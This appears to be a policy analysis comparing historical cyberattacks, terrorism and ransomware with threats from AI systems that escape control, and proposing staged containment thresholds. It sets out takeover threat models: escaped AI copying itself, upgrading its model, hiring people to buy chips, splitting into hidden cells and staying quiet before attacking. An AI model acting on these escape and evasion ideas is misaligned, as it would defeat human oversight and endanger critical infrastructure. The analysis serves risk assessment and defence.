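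### Harm and duration

The premise concerns the worst harm such actors have done, so the six cases below are not a random sample, and most are among the costliest or deadliest of their kind.

| Case | Duration | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years | None known | No reliable total |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours to spread, weeks or months to repair | None confirmed | About $10 billion |
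| Change Healthcare attack, 2024 | Nine days from break-in to encryption, then months of disruption | Unknown | $3.1 billion to the company's owner in 2024 |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Months of intrusion before the theft | None known | $6.3 billion stolen, more than $2.9 billion of it since frozen or recovered |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Under two hours, by an organization 13 years old | 2,977, not counting the hijackers | $33 billion to $36 billion in New York City by June 2002 |
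| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | Two attacks after about four years of work on weapons | 22 | Small by comparison |

The harm these actors did had little relation to how long they lasted. NotPetya, the most costly of the computer attacks, ended very soon after it began. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 through accounting software that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but its creators had kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying the ransom could not recover the files. It spread without human help, using a tool stolen from American intelligence and another program that collected passwords from a computer's memory. It could therefore take passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

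Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva's *Pirates without Borders* (2020) identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Their reported losses ranged from $15 million at the advertising firm WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, and totaled about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, the companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times as much, because they could not get deliveries or supplies. The combined total of about $9.1 billion is close to the $10 billion that Information Security Buzz's *NotPetya* (2019) and many other accounts give. But it leaves out every company in Ukraine, the attack's target, as well as hospitals and government agencies elsewhere, so the true figure may be higher.

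Conficker infected far more machines but did much less to them. It cost Manchester's city council about £1.5 million and reportedly grounded some French naval aircraft. Its operators briefly used it to sell fake antivirus software in April 2009 and then mostly left it alone.

The programs that last tend to be mild, partly because people remove software that does obvious damage. A computer that NotPetya had wiped could not infect another, and its owner noticed at once, while Conficker's victims often had no idea that anything was wrong. This weakens the third premise as evidence about ability, since we would expect long-lived programs to have done little harm even if some of them could have done a great deal. A program could also stay mild for years and do its damage at the end.

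The Binance theft did depend on patience. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers reached engineers' computers through a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own AI tools. American investigators blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the exchange closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that it had replaced all of them by 12 November. The theft moved wealth without destroying it, and most of the loss fell on one very rich company. The money could do more harm later. Greig quotes a post by Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, saying that North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction.

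### Deaths in hospitals

Ransomware has probably killed people, although it is hard to identify the victims. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, using records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

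The true toll is presumably higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients, patients in other countries, and people harmed by longer ambulance trips to other hospitals. But the estimate rests on a modest number of attacks, and the hospitals that criminals break into may differ from others in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

Individual deaths are much harder to attribute. In September 2020 an ambulance took a woman to Wuppertal because ransomware had disabled the university hospital in nearby Düsseldorf. She died, but German prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death. The evidence was stronger in London, where the Qilin group attacked a company that runs blood tests for several hospitals in June 2024. A year later one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

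The Change Healthcare attack may have caused more deaths than any of these, because it interrupted payments and prescriptions across the country. In a survey of almost a thousand American hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorizing treatment. Nobody has published a credible count of deaths, and a count might miss a small rise spread over thousands of hospitals and pharmacies.

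### Three meanings of catastrophe

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets one of the lowest thresholds for catastrophic harm. It requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk" and publish how they manage it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

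None of the six cases involved such a model, but the harm in some of them would be large enough to meet the law's thresholds. The Binance theft would easily meet the one for property loss, since the law counts intangible property and more than $3 billion is still missing after the recoveries. The September 11 attacks would meet the thresholds for both property loss and deaths. NotPetya and the Change Healthcare attack would probably meet the property threshold too, though much of their cost was lost business, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as lost property. The hospital deaths would not meet the threshold of 50, because the estimate of 42 to 67 deaths combines many separate attacks.

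Whether Aum Shinrikyo's March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway meets a casualty threshold depends on the number chosen. The attack killed 14 people, one of whom died of its effects 25 years later, and an early hospital count listed 17 patients in critical condition and 37 in severe condition. Those casualties are enough to meet a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. They might well have fallen short of the threshold of more than 100 people given in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53.

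So five of the six cases would plausibly count as catastrophes under the final law, and by that standard the third premise is false. The standard suits the law's purpose, which is to decide what companies must plan for, because a billion-dollar accident is well worth planning for.

Mass death is a much higher threshold. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) use the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event that inflicts "enormous losses often having a large non-monetary component". Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. That is nearly 80 times as many deaths as in the September 11 attacks and more than 10,000 times as many as in Aum's two sarin attacks combined.

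None of these cases came close to causing the most severe harm, a permanent loss of human control over the future. The FARC probably came closest to taking something from a government for a long time, but the Colombian army went back into the FARC's zone after about three years.

The third premise is therefore true for the two higher meanings and false for the lowest. People who use the comparison to reassure others usually mean one of the higher two. A minister who hears that a persistent AI would not be "catastrophic" should ask whether that rules out an attack like NotPetya every few months.

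### Attackers who could not do more

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill far more people than it did. The cult had thousands of members, trained scientists and assets once estimated at around a billion dollars, and from 1990 it worked on both biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the program in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with members in prison. The biological work failed completely. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin from trucks, and nobody fell ill. In 1993 it released anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell, but there was no other effect because the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines.

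The chemical program did better, but it never came close to making the 70 tons of sarin the cult had planned. The plant had leaks and accidents. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that police had found traces of sarin near one of the cult's sites, members destroyed most of their stock. That March, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch for the subway attack and released it by a crude method.

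Danzig and colleagues attribute these failures partly to a lack of hands-on skill, which reading could not replace, and partly to secrecy. The leaders gave the most sensitive work to trusted members rather than looking for better-qualified people. Other underground groups face the same trade-off between secrecy and effectiveness. The researchers still compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless attempts are little evidence that the next will be harmless. Police pressure on Aum was weak until the end, and with more time the plant might have worked.

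Hackers face a different obstacle. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that a covert cyber operation can rarely be fast, intense and well controlled at once. Hackers have to work inside a system that somebody else designed, without its owner noticing. To cause serious damage they must get deep into it, which takes time or raises the risk of discovery. If they hurry, they understand the system less well, and their attack either does little or does something they didn't intend.

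Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations in Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers also seem to have tried to disable safety equipment, which could have led to lasting physical damage, but a programming mistake made that part fail. NotPetya was fast and intense, but its makers lost control of it. It spread around the world and even reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

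### Criminals who had reasons to stop

A ransomware group needs victims who can pay and banks or exchanges that can move the money. In May 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for nearly a week, and drivers emptied filling stations across several states. DarkSide said it only wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and it promised to check its affiliates' targets in future.

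The thieves who robbed Binance had the same interest. They held more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency and had to sell it, so a collapse in prices would have cost them as well. But criminals who need a working economy can still do a lot of harm to one part of it, so motives of this kind are weak protection for any particular victim. ALPHV had a rule against attacking hospitals and dropped it once the FBI had damaged its business.

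DarkSide shut down within days of its statement, saying it had lost its servers and was under pressure from the United States. The FBI recovered about half of the $4.4 million ransom. Regret about the publicity and fear of its opponents both gave the group reason to stop, and there is no way to tell which mattered more.

### Reprisal and repair

Reprisals have been uneven. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Fortune (2018) reported that the two governments "vaguely threatened retaliation", while the White House called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The United States then imposed sanctions and in 2020 charged six Russian intelligence officers, but their service went on attacking Ukraine. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, lost its base in Afghanistan to reprisals within three months of the September 11 attacks.

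That response also did enormous harm. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2021 that the wars the United States fought after September 11 had directly killed about 900,000 people, some 300 times as many as the attacks, and had cost the country $8 trillion. An actor that can provoke a powerful state into a disastrous reaction can therefore cause much more damage than it could do by itself.

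Repairing the damage has limited harm more reliably than retaliating against the attackers. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while handling about 80% of its usual volume by hand. It was also lucky. According to *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018), the worm wiped every copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network except one, which survived because the office in Ghana that held it had lost power before the attack.

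Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya caused losses for the customers of the eight companies, mainly those with few other suppliers, but no significant losses for the customers' own customers. The affected customers drew on savings and bank credit to keep up investment and employment, and many found new suppliers.

NotPetya had not damaged other companies and their banks, so they could help its victims. Similarly, after the attack on Change Healthcare, the company's owner lent about $9 billion to doctors and hospitals that were not getting paid. An attack on most banks, suppliers and utilities at the same time would leave far fewer able to help, so repair might fail.

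The Binance case combined the two kinds of response. The Secret Service began freezing stolen coins within minutes, and the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) reports that over $2.9 billion was frozen, seized or returned in under four weeks. Greig reports that the thieves moved the money through about 12,000 accounts on 11 blockchains, using a new account every 25 seconds. Analysts thought they used ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. The response was fast and well prepared, but it saved less than half of the money.

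### A threat with almost no record of harm

In May 2023 Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies in the United States and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The choice of victims made little sense for spying, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or a war. China denies involvement.

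One victim was the utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. The hackers were in its network for more than 300 days in 2023. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found that the hackers had taken information about how the utility operated its equipment and the layout of its grid. Someone planning to sabotage the utility would need this information, which would be hard to sell.

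No one has reported that Volt Typhoon has ever switched anything off. Its row in the table would show five years, no deaths and little cost beyond that of removing it, which would make it look like Conficker. An analyst who judged capacity by past harm would rank it below a criminal gang that steals from dentists.

It is uncertain how much damage Volt Typhoon could do. Access is only the start of such an attack, and the Ukrainian blackouts were short even though the hackers there had prepared carefully. American utilities might recover as quickly, or they might take longer because they depend more on automatic controls than Ukraine's did. Still, the most plausible reason Volt Typhoon has done so little harm is that the Chinese government hasn't ordered any. Its record is therefore some evidence of China's intentions so far, but almost no evidence of the hackers' abilities.

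An escaped AI that was quiet for a year would raise the same doubt. It might be too weak to do damage, have no goal of doing any, or be waiting.

### The same limits applied to an AI

Among these cases, the actors with the most destructive aims, such as Aum, lacked skill, while the most skilled, such as Volt Typhoon, had reasons to hold back. AI could combine destructive aims with skill, either by making people like Aum's leaders more capable or by becoming a skilled actor with such aims of its own.

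Better AI most directly removes the limit set by lack of skill. An AI could have told Aum that its anthrax was harmless, which is why developers train their models to refuse such help and why SB 53 lists expert assistance with these weapons first. But an AI on a network can't do physical work, so people would still have to buy materials, run a plant despite leaks and avoid the police.

Attacks through computers involve fewer such problems. Dubber and Lazar argue that even a robot weapon that escaped human control would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep attacking. They overstate the difference, since an AI needs computing power, which people can cut off. But they are right that a military AI built to attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water would still be designed for those targets if its owners lost control of it. The reassuring argument depends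 on criminals wanting to be paid, a motive such a system would not have.

Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. Some of them extended recent trends and estimated in 2026 that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. If progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei wrote, they may become feasible before 2028. The researchers thought early versions were unlikely to escape their operators' control and keep themselves running, and expected fear of escalation to restrain most governments that used them. They worried more about criminals, who could gain skills that only the best intelligence agencies have now, and about local utilities and hospitals, which already struggle to keep up with attacks.

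Maschmeyer's trilemma would still apply to such an agent, but it would be less of a constraint. Thousands of copies could study a target's network at once, which would shorten preparation. But they could not practice on a power station they had never seen, and some mistakes would appear only during the attack. Control also matters less to some attackers than to others. Russia wanted to hurt Ukraine and had reasons not to hurt Rosneft. An AI that didn't care whom it harmed could give up control in exchange for speed and intensity, as happened by accident with NotPetya. The trilemma explains why cyberattacks have disappointed governments that had a particular purpose, but it gives less protection against an attacker without one.

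The need for a working economy might restrain an AI for longer than one would expect. An AI that runs on other people's machines needs electricity and a network, so a general blackout would shut it down. As long as it wanted to keep running and had no power supply of its own, it would have a stronger reason than any ransomware group to keep the power on. That would not stop it from stealing money or damaging places it did not depend on, and people who used an AI for their own ends might not care whether it survived.

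An AI would be hard to deter because it has no territory to bomb and no officers to imprison. But a large attack would still end the neglect that had allowed the AI to persist. If the AI understood this, it would have a reason to do little harm until it could withstand the response, and defenders would see a long quiet period followed by an attack.

A government could also retaliate against the wrong party. If an AI accidentally got into computers connected with nuclear forces, the government that owned them might mistake this for a rival's attack and have very little time to decide how to respond. An AI could contribute to mass death this way even if it had no ability or wish to cause it directly.

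Running many copies might help a rogue AI less than it seems to. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant pointed out that rogue AI agents would have a huge amount of skilled labor, more than any criminal organization. Another replied that more labor would make them easier to detect and shut down. Every copy would need computing power, the second participant argued, and it would be relatively easy to stop the agents from spending money on chips, even if nobody could stop them from committing crimes to raise it.

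The first participant doubted that it would be easy. Many chips around the world are privately owned, sellers often ask few questions, and the agents could hire people to buy chips. Another commenter had just rented three servers, each with eight H100 chips, without proving their identity. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, finding one would not reveal the rest.

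Both sides may be right, because they were partly discussing different goals. Splitting into separate cells would help the agents survive but, as with human underground groups, would make it harder to use all that labor for one large attack. The participant who defended the agents' ability to survive conceded this, and thought that taking over or causing significant damage would probably require much greater abilities or many more resources. A third possibility was that the agents would already have important military roles. They would then not need to persist as fugitives, since their owners would have given them the access that Volt Typhoon spent years acquiring.

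### The worst event so far is not a ceiling

NotPetya was the most costly piece of hostile software in the three decades after the Morris worm of 1988, but that doesn't show that it was close to the worst such software can do. The same inference would have failed badly for terrorism. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyzed more than 13,000 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. Anyone who in 2000 had treated the deadliest attack on record as a limit would have been wrong by that factor within two years.

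Deaths in terrorist attacks are distributed more like a power law than like human heights, which cluster around an average. Very large attacks are therefore rare, but not extremely rare. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the chance of x or more deaths falls roughly in proportion to x^−1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare (10^1.4).

The data include about a thousand attacks with ten or more deaths. Each had about a 0.04% chance (275^−1.4) of killing at least 2,749 people, the figure Clauset and Woodard used for September 11. Over a thousand attacks, that gives a 32% chance of at least one on that scale. Clauset and Woodard tried several shapes for the curve and allowed for gaps in the data, and their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%. They got similar results when they left out everything after 1998, so the earlier record already implied that an attack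 of that size could happen, even though it would be unusual.

Another thousand attacks of this kind would carry the same 32% chance of one on the scale of September 11. If one did reach that scale, it would have a 38% chance of being at least twice as deadly (2^−1.4) and a 4% chance of being at least ten times as deadly. This pattern must stop holding above some death toll, if only because the number of people is finite, but the data do not show where.

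Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a similar pattern in the number of people whose personal data a single breach exposes. If damage from hostile software also follows this pattern, NotPetya is only the largest event in a limited sample. The record also could not include an event that left nobody alive.

AI could raise the risk by making attacks more frequent, even if no single attack became worse. If there were ten thousand attacks instead of one thousand and the curve stayed the same, the 32% chance would become 98%. If AI also made the typical attack more damaging, the curve would change, and the figures from before 2007 would be too low by an amount that nobody could calculate from them.

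## Where to place the point at which an AI can no longer be contained

Since nobody can calculate how much damage an attack by an AI might do, governments need to know how long they would have to prevent one. The warning interval ends when people can no longer contain the AI, and there are at least three places to put that end point:

- **Persistence:** an AI system can keep running somewhere without human help, despite the routine removal that any unwanted software faces.
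- **Growth:** it can keep gaining computing power while governments and companies are seriously trying to remove it.
- **Harm:** it can cause unacceptable harm before anyone is able to remove it.

Each end point is the date on which some AI system first has the ability, whether or not that system has escaped.

### How to recognize each end point

To tell whether an AI persists, researchers would have to measure how long its copies last, which the three experiments of 2026 did not do. A better test would release an AI on an isolated network, let staff carry out their usual updates and repairs, and record how often a working copy was still running three months later. Conficker, the closest past case, shows why survival alone should not be taken to mean that defenders have lost. It was hard to get rid of, but it was shrinking every year and doing very little.

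In the model of spread and removal, an AI can no longer be contained once it spreads faster than defenders can remove it, even at their fastest. Defenders can only find out how fast that is by holding drills. They should count the AI's computing power as well as its devices. A million television boxes have about as much computing power as 20 data-center chips. If an AI lost half of those boxes but gained 20 chips, it would have 50% more computing power.

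The Kimwolf botnet came closest to growing faster than defenders could clean it up. It controlled more than two million devices only weeks after defenders had repeatedly taken down its command domains. But it had human operators, and the takedowns did not clean any devices, so nobody knows whether it could have outgrown a serious clean-up. People could easily make the mistake of concluding that nothing can stop an AI when they have not yet tried very hard.

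If the point is defined by harm, researchers would have to compare how long the AI needs to do unacceptable damage with how long defenders need to stop it. The closest case is NotPetya, which spread before most victims could react. Whether its cost of about $10 billion is unacceptable depends on the threshold, and OpenAI alone has two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya would probably meet the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one.

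People may recognize this end point too late, because the clearest evidence that an AI can do such harm is the harm itself. The record of Volt Typhoon shows that a quiet period reveals little about a group's ability to do harm.

The three abilities may also arrive in a different order. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its Astra models might have reached the highest level of hacking ability it defines. Before Astra's release, OpenAI explained that a model qualifies for that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra needs a data center, so it could not persist on hijacked cameras. It might still do serious damage in the hours before OpenAI noticed and switched it off.

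### An invented timeline

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first clear warning comes at month 0, and that AI systems become able to persist at month 6, to grow at month 18 and to do unacceptable harm at month 30. The warning interval is then 6, 18 or 30 months, depending on which of these abilities defines the point at which AI can no longer be contained. Two advisers who expected the same events could therefore give a minister different answers, one saying that half a year was left and the other two and a half years.

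Faster progress shortens all three intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a more extreme benchmark, in which each new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. The table shows the effect of each speed, starting from month 0.

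| Rate of progress | Persistence | Growth | Harm | Gap between one ability and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Double | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Five times | Month 1.2 | Month 3.6 | Month 6 | 2.4 months |

Suppose a government needs eight months after the warning to get a large removal program working. At the expected rate of progress, the program starts two months after AI becomes able to persist but ten months before it can outgrow removal. At double the rate, the program starts only one month before AI can outgrow removal. At five times the rate, it starts two months after AI can already do unacceptable harm. The choice of end point therefore matters most when progress is fairly slow, because when progress is very fast the government is late by any definition.

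Faster AI progress does not shorten the time people take to recognize a warning. In the RubyGems case, that took about four months. With the same delay and AI progressing twice as fast, people would understand the warning a month after AI had become able to persist.

The table probably exaggerates the effect on persistence and growth, because neither depends only on AI research. Both also depend on how much memory household devices such as televisions have, and faster AI progress doesn't make people replace those devices sooner.

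### A weak system may not stay weak

The strongest reason to end the interval at persistence is that an AI system could improve after it escaped. Older malware improved only when its operators updated it. But an AI that spreads by installing models on other machines already has most of the skills needed to replace its own model with a better one that someone else has trained and published. Tolerating such a system because it is weak may therefore give it time to improve.

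In the Palisade experiment, Air and colleagues tested two successive versions of a Qwen model with the same number of parameters on the same type of chip. The older version took full control of the target in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. The newer one took control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%, or 4 runs out of 31. With so few runs, the difference in copying could be luck, but the difference in break-ins is probably too large for that. An escaped system that upgraded to a newer model could thus become much better at hacking without any new hardware.

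By December 2026 the best open-weight models were also only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. In the invented timeline, if closed models can do unacceptable harm at month 30, an escaped system might be able to download a model with the same ability between months 33 and 37. But models small enough to run on a television box are further behind.

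An AI with aims of its own might avoid such an upgrade, because a different model might not share those aims. The new model might also refuse to take part. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but the newer of the two smaller versions never refused in 31 runs. Neither obstacle would help much against a criminal who chose the new model and tested it first. Agents that consist mainly of text files are meant to work with whatever model is available, so the first obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

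### Why persistence is too early

If an AI counted as uncontainable once it could persist, the threshold would be one that criminals already meet. By that standard, the Sality botnet was uncontainable for most of its life, yet defenders eventually dismantled it. Against an AI that can only persist, defenders still have most of the effective responses, such as disconnecting infected homes and checking who rents powerful chips.

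The possibility of upgrades doesn't remove these options. In the invented timeline, a system that escapes at month 6 cannot download the ability to do unacceptable harm until month 33 at the earliest, which leaves at least 27 months to find it. This is a good reason to start removing it at month 6 rather than declare containment lost. If people believed that containment had already failed when the system had only slowed down televisions, they might stop looking for copies or accept extreme measures, such as shutting down the internet.

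Defenders can upgrade too. They can use the best closed models months before open-weight models match them, and could use that time to fix flaws that an escaped system would otherwise exploit. But this lead does little to protect a small hospital that takes a year to install an update.

The persistence end point may also have passed already, because some current open-weight models could probably last for months against opposition as weak as Conficker faced. If so, the interval is already over, and defining it by this end point can't help a government plan.

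Growth is a better end point than persistence. An AI can no longer be contained once it grows despite everything its opponents are willing to do. If it only persists at a low level, it is suppressed and therefore contained. Defenders should measure growth in capability as well as in number of copies, because a system that gets a better model every few months is becoming more dangerous even if the number of infected machines stays constant. They also need to track its ability to do harm separately, since it may gain that ability before its growth becomes impossible to stop.

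### Replication in the companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both used to treat replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) classified a model as a Critical risk if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI would not develop such a model further unless safeguards reduced the risk. It reasoned that the model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

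The 2025 version moved replication to a list of research topics because OpenAI considered its analysis of the danger too immature to base rules on. OpenAI's strict rules still cover hacking, so they would apply to a worm that breaks into other machines. These rules apply only to "net new" risks, meaning outcomes that nobody could have brought about at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Persistence alone would arguably not qualify, since botnets had already persisted for years by then.

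Anthropic removed autonomous replication from its thresholds in two steps. Air and colleagues report that its first policy, from September 2023, made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that a version from October 2024 reduced it to a "checkpoint" with no automatic consequences. The third version, from February 2026, left it out of the thresholds. The version that took effect in July 2026 also has no threshold for replication. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for the automation of research.

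Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on frameworks like these when they wrote their AI laws, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI. OpenAI's document for complying with those laws includes three levels of loss-of-control risk. A model at the highest level might be able to acquire resources and "expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is almost exactly the growth end point.

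However, OpenAI calls these levels exploratory and expects they may change substantially. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In late September the company was still working on a further framework to cover its new training safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The companies had good reasons to drop a threshold at persistence, but neither has yet replaced it with a firm threshold at growth.

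### What a threshold with several stages would require

A single threshold forces people to choose between acting too early and acting too late. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests models for seven kinds of risk, including self-replication, using two thresholds, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. The three end points could similarly serve as stages.

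| Once AI is able to | Developers would | Governments would |
|---|---|---|
| Persist | Test how long copies last, report every escape, and test open-weight models before release | Fund a permanent removal team, hold drills and track infected machines |
| Grow despite removal | Keep the weights of such models private, and isolate and monitor them during training | Order providers to disconnect infected homes and chip-rental companies to check customers |
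| Do unacceptable harm before removal | Halt development until they can show that their safeguards work | Prepare hospitals, power companies and waterworks for attacks that nobody stops in time |

The persistence stage requires little of governments and companies beyond what careful ones should already be doing. Developers of open-weight models have the heaviest duty, because nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Before releasing a model, they would need to test for growth as well as persistence, and account for improvements that other people could make later.

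Responding at the growth stage takes a lot of time and computing power. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

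A company with competitors might not bear such costs alone for long. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Governments would therefore have to impose the measures for growth and harm on every developer, preferably in several countries at once.

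At the harm stage, developers will want to know exactly what they have to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI kept many tasks involving the model paused but continued those that met its new security requirements. That may have been sensible, since it prioritized safety research. But if a rule lets the developer decide when the safeguards are good enough, outsiders need a way to check that decision.

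Governments also have to start preparing for each stage before it arrives. In the invented timeline, customer checks at companies that rent out chips must be ready by month 18. If the checks take a year to set up, the work can wait until month 6, when AI becomes able to persist. At double the rate of progress, the checks must be ready by month 9, so the work should have begun three months before the first warning. At five times the rate, it should have begun more than eight months before that warning.
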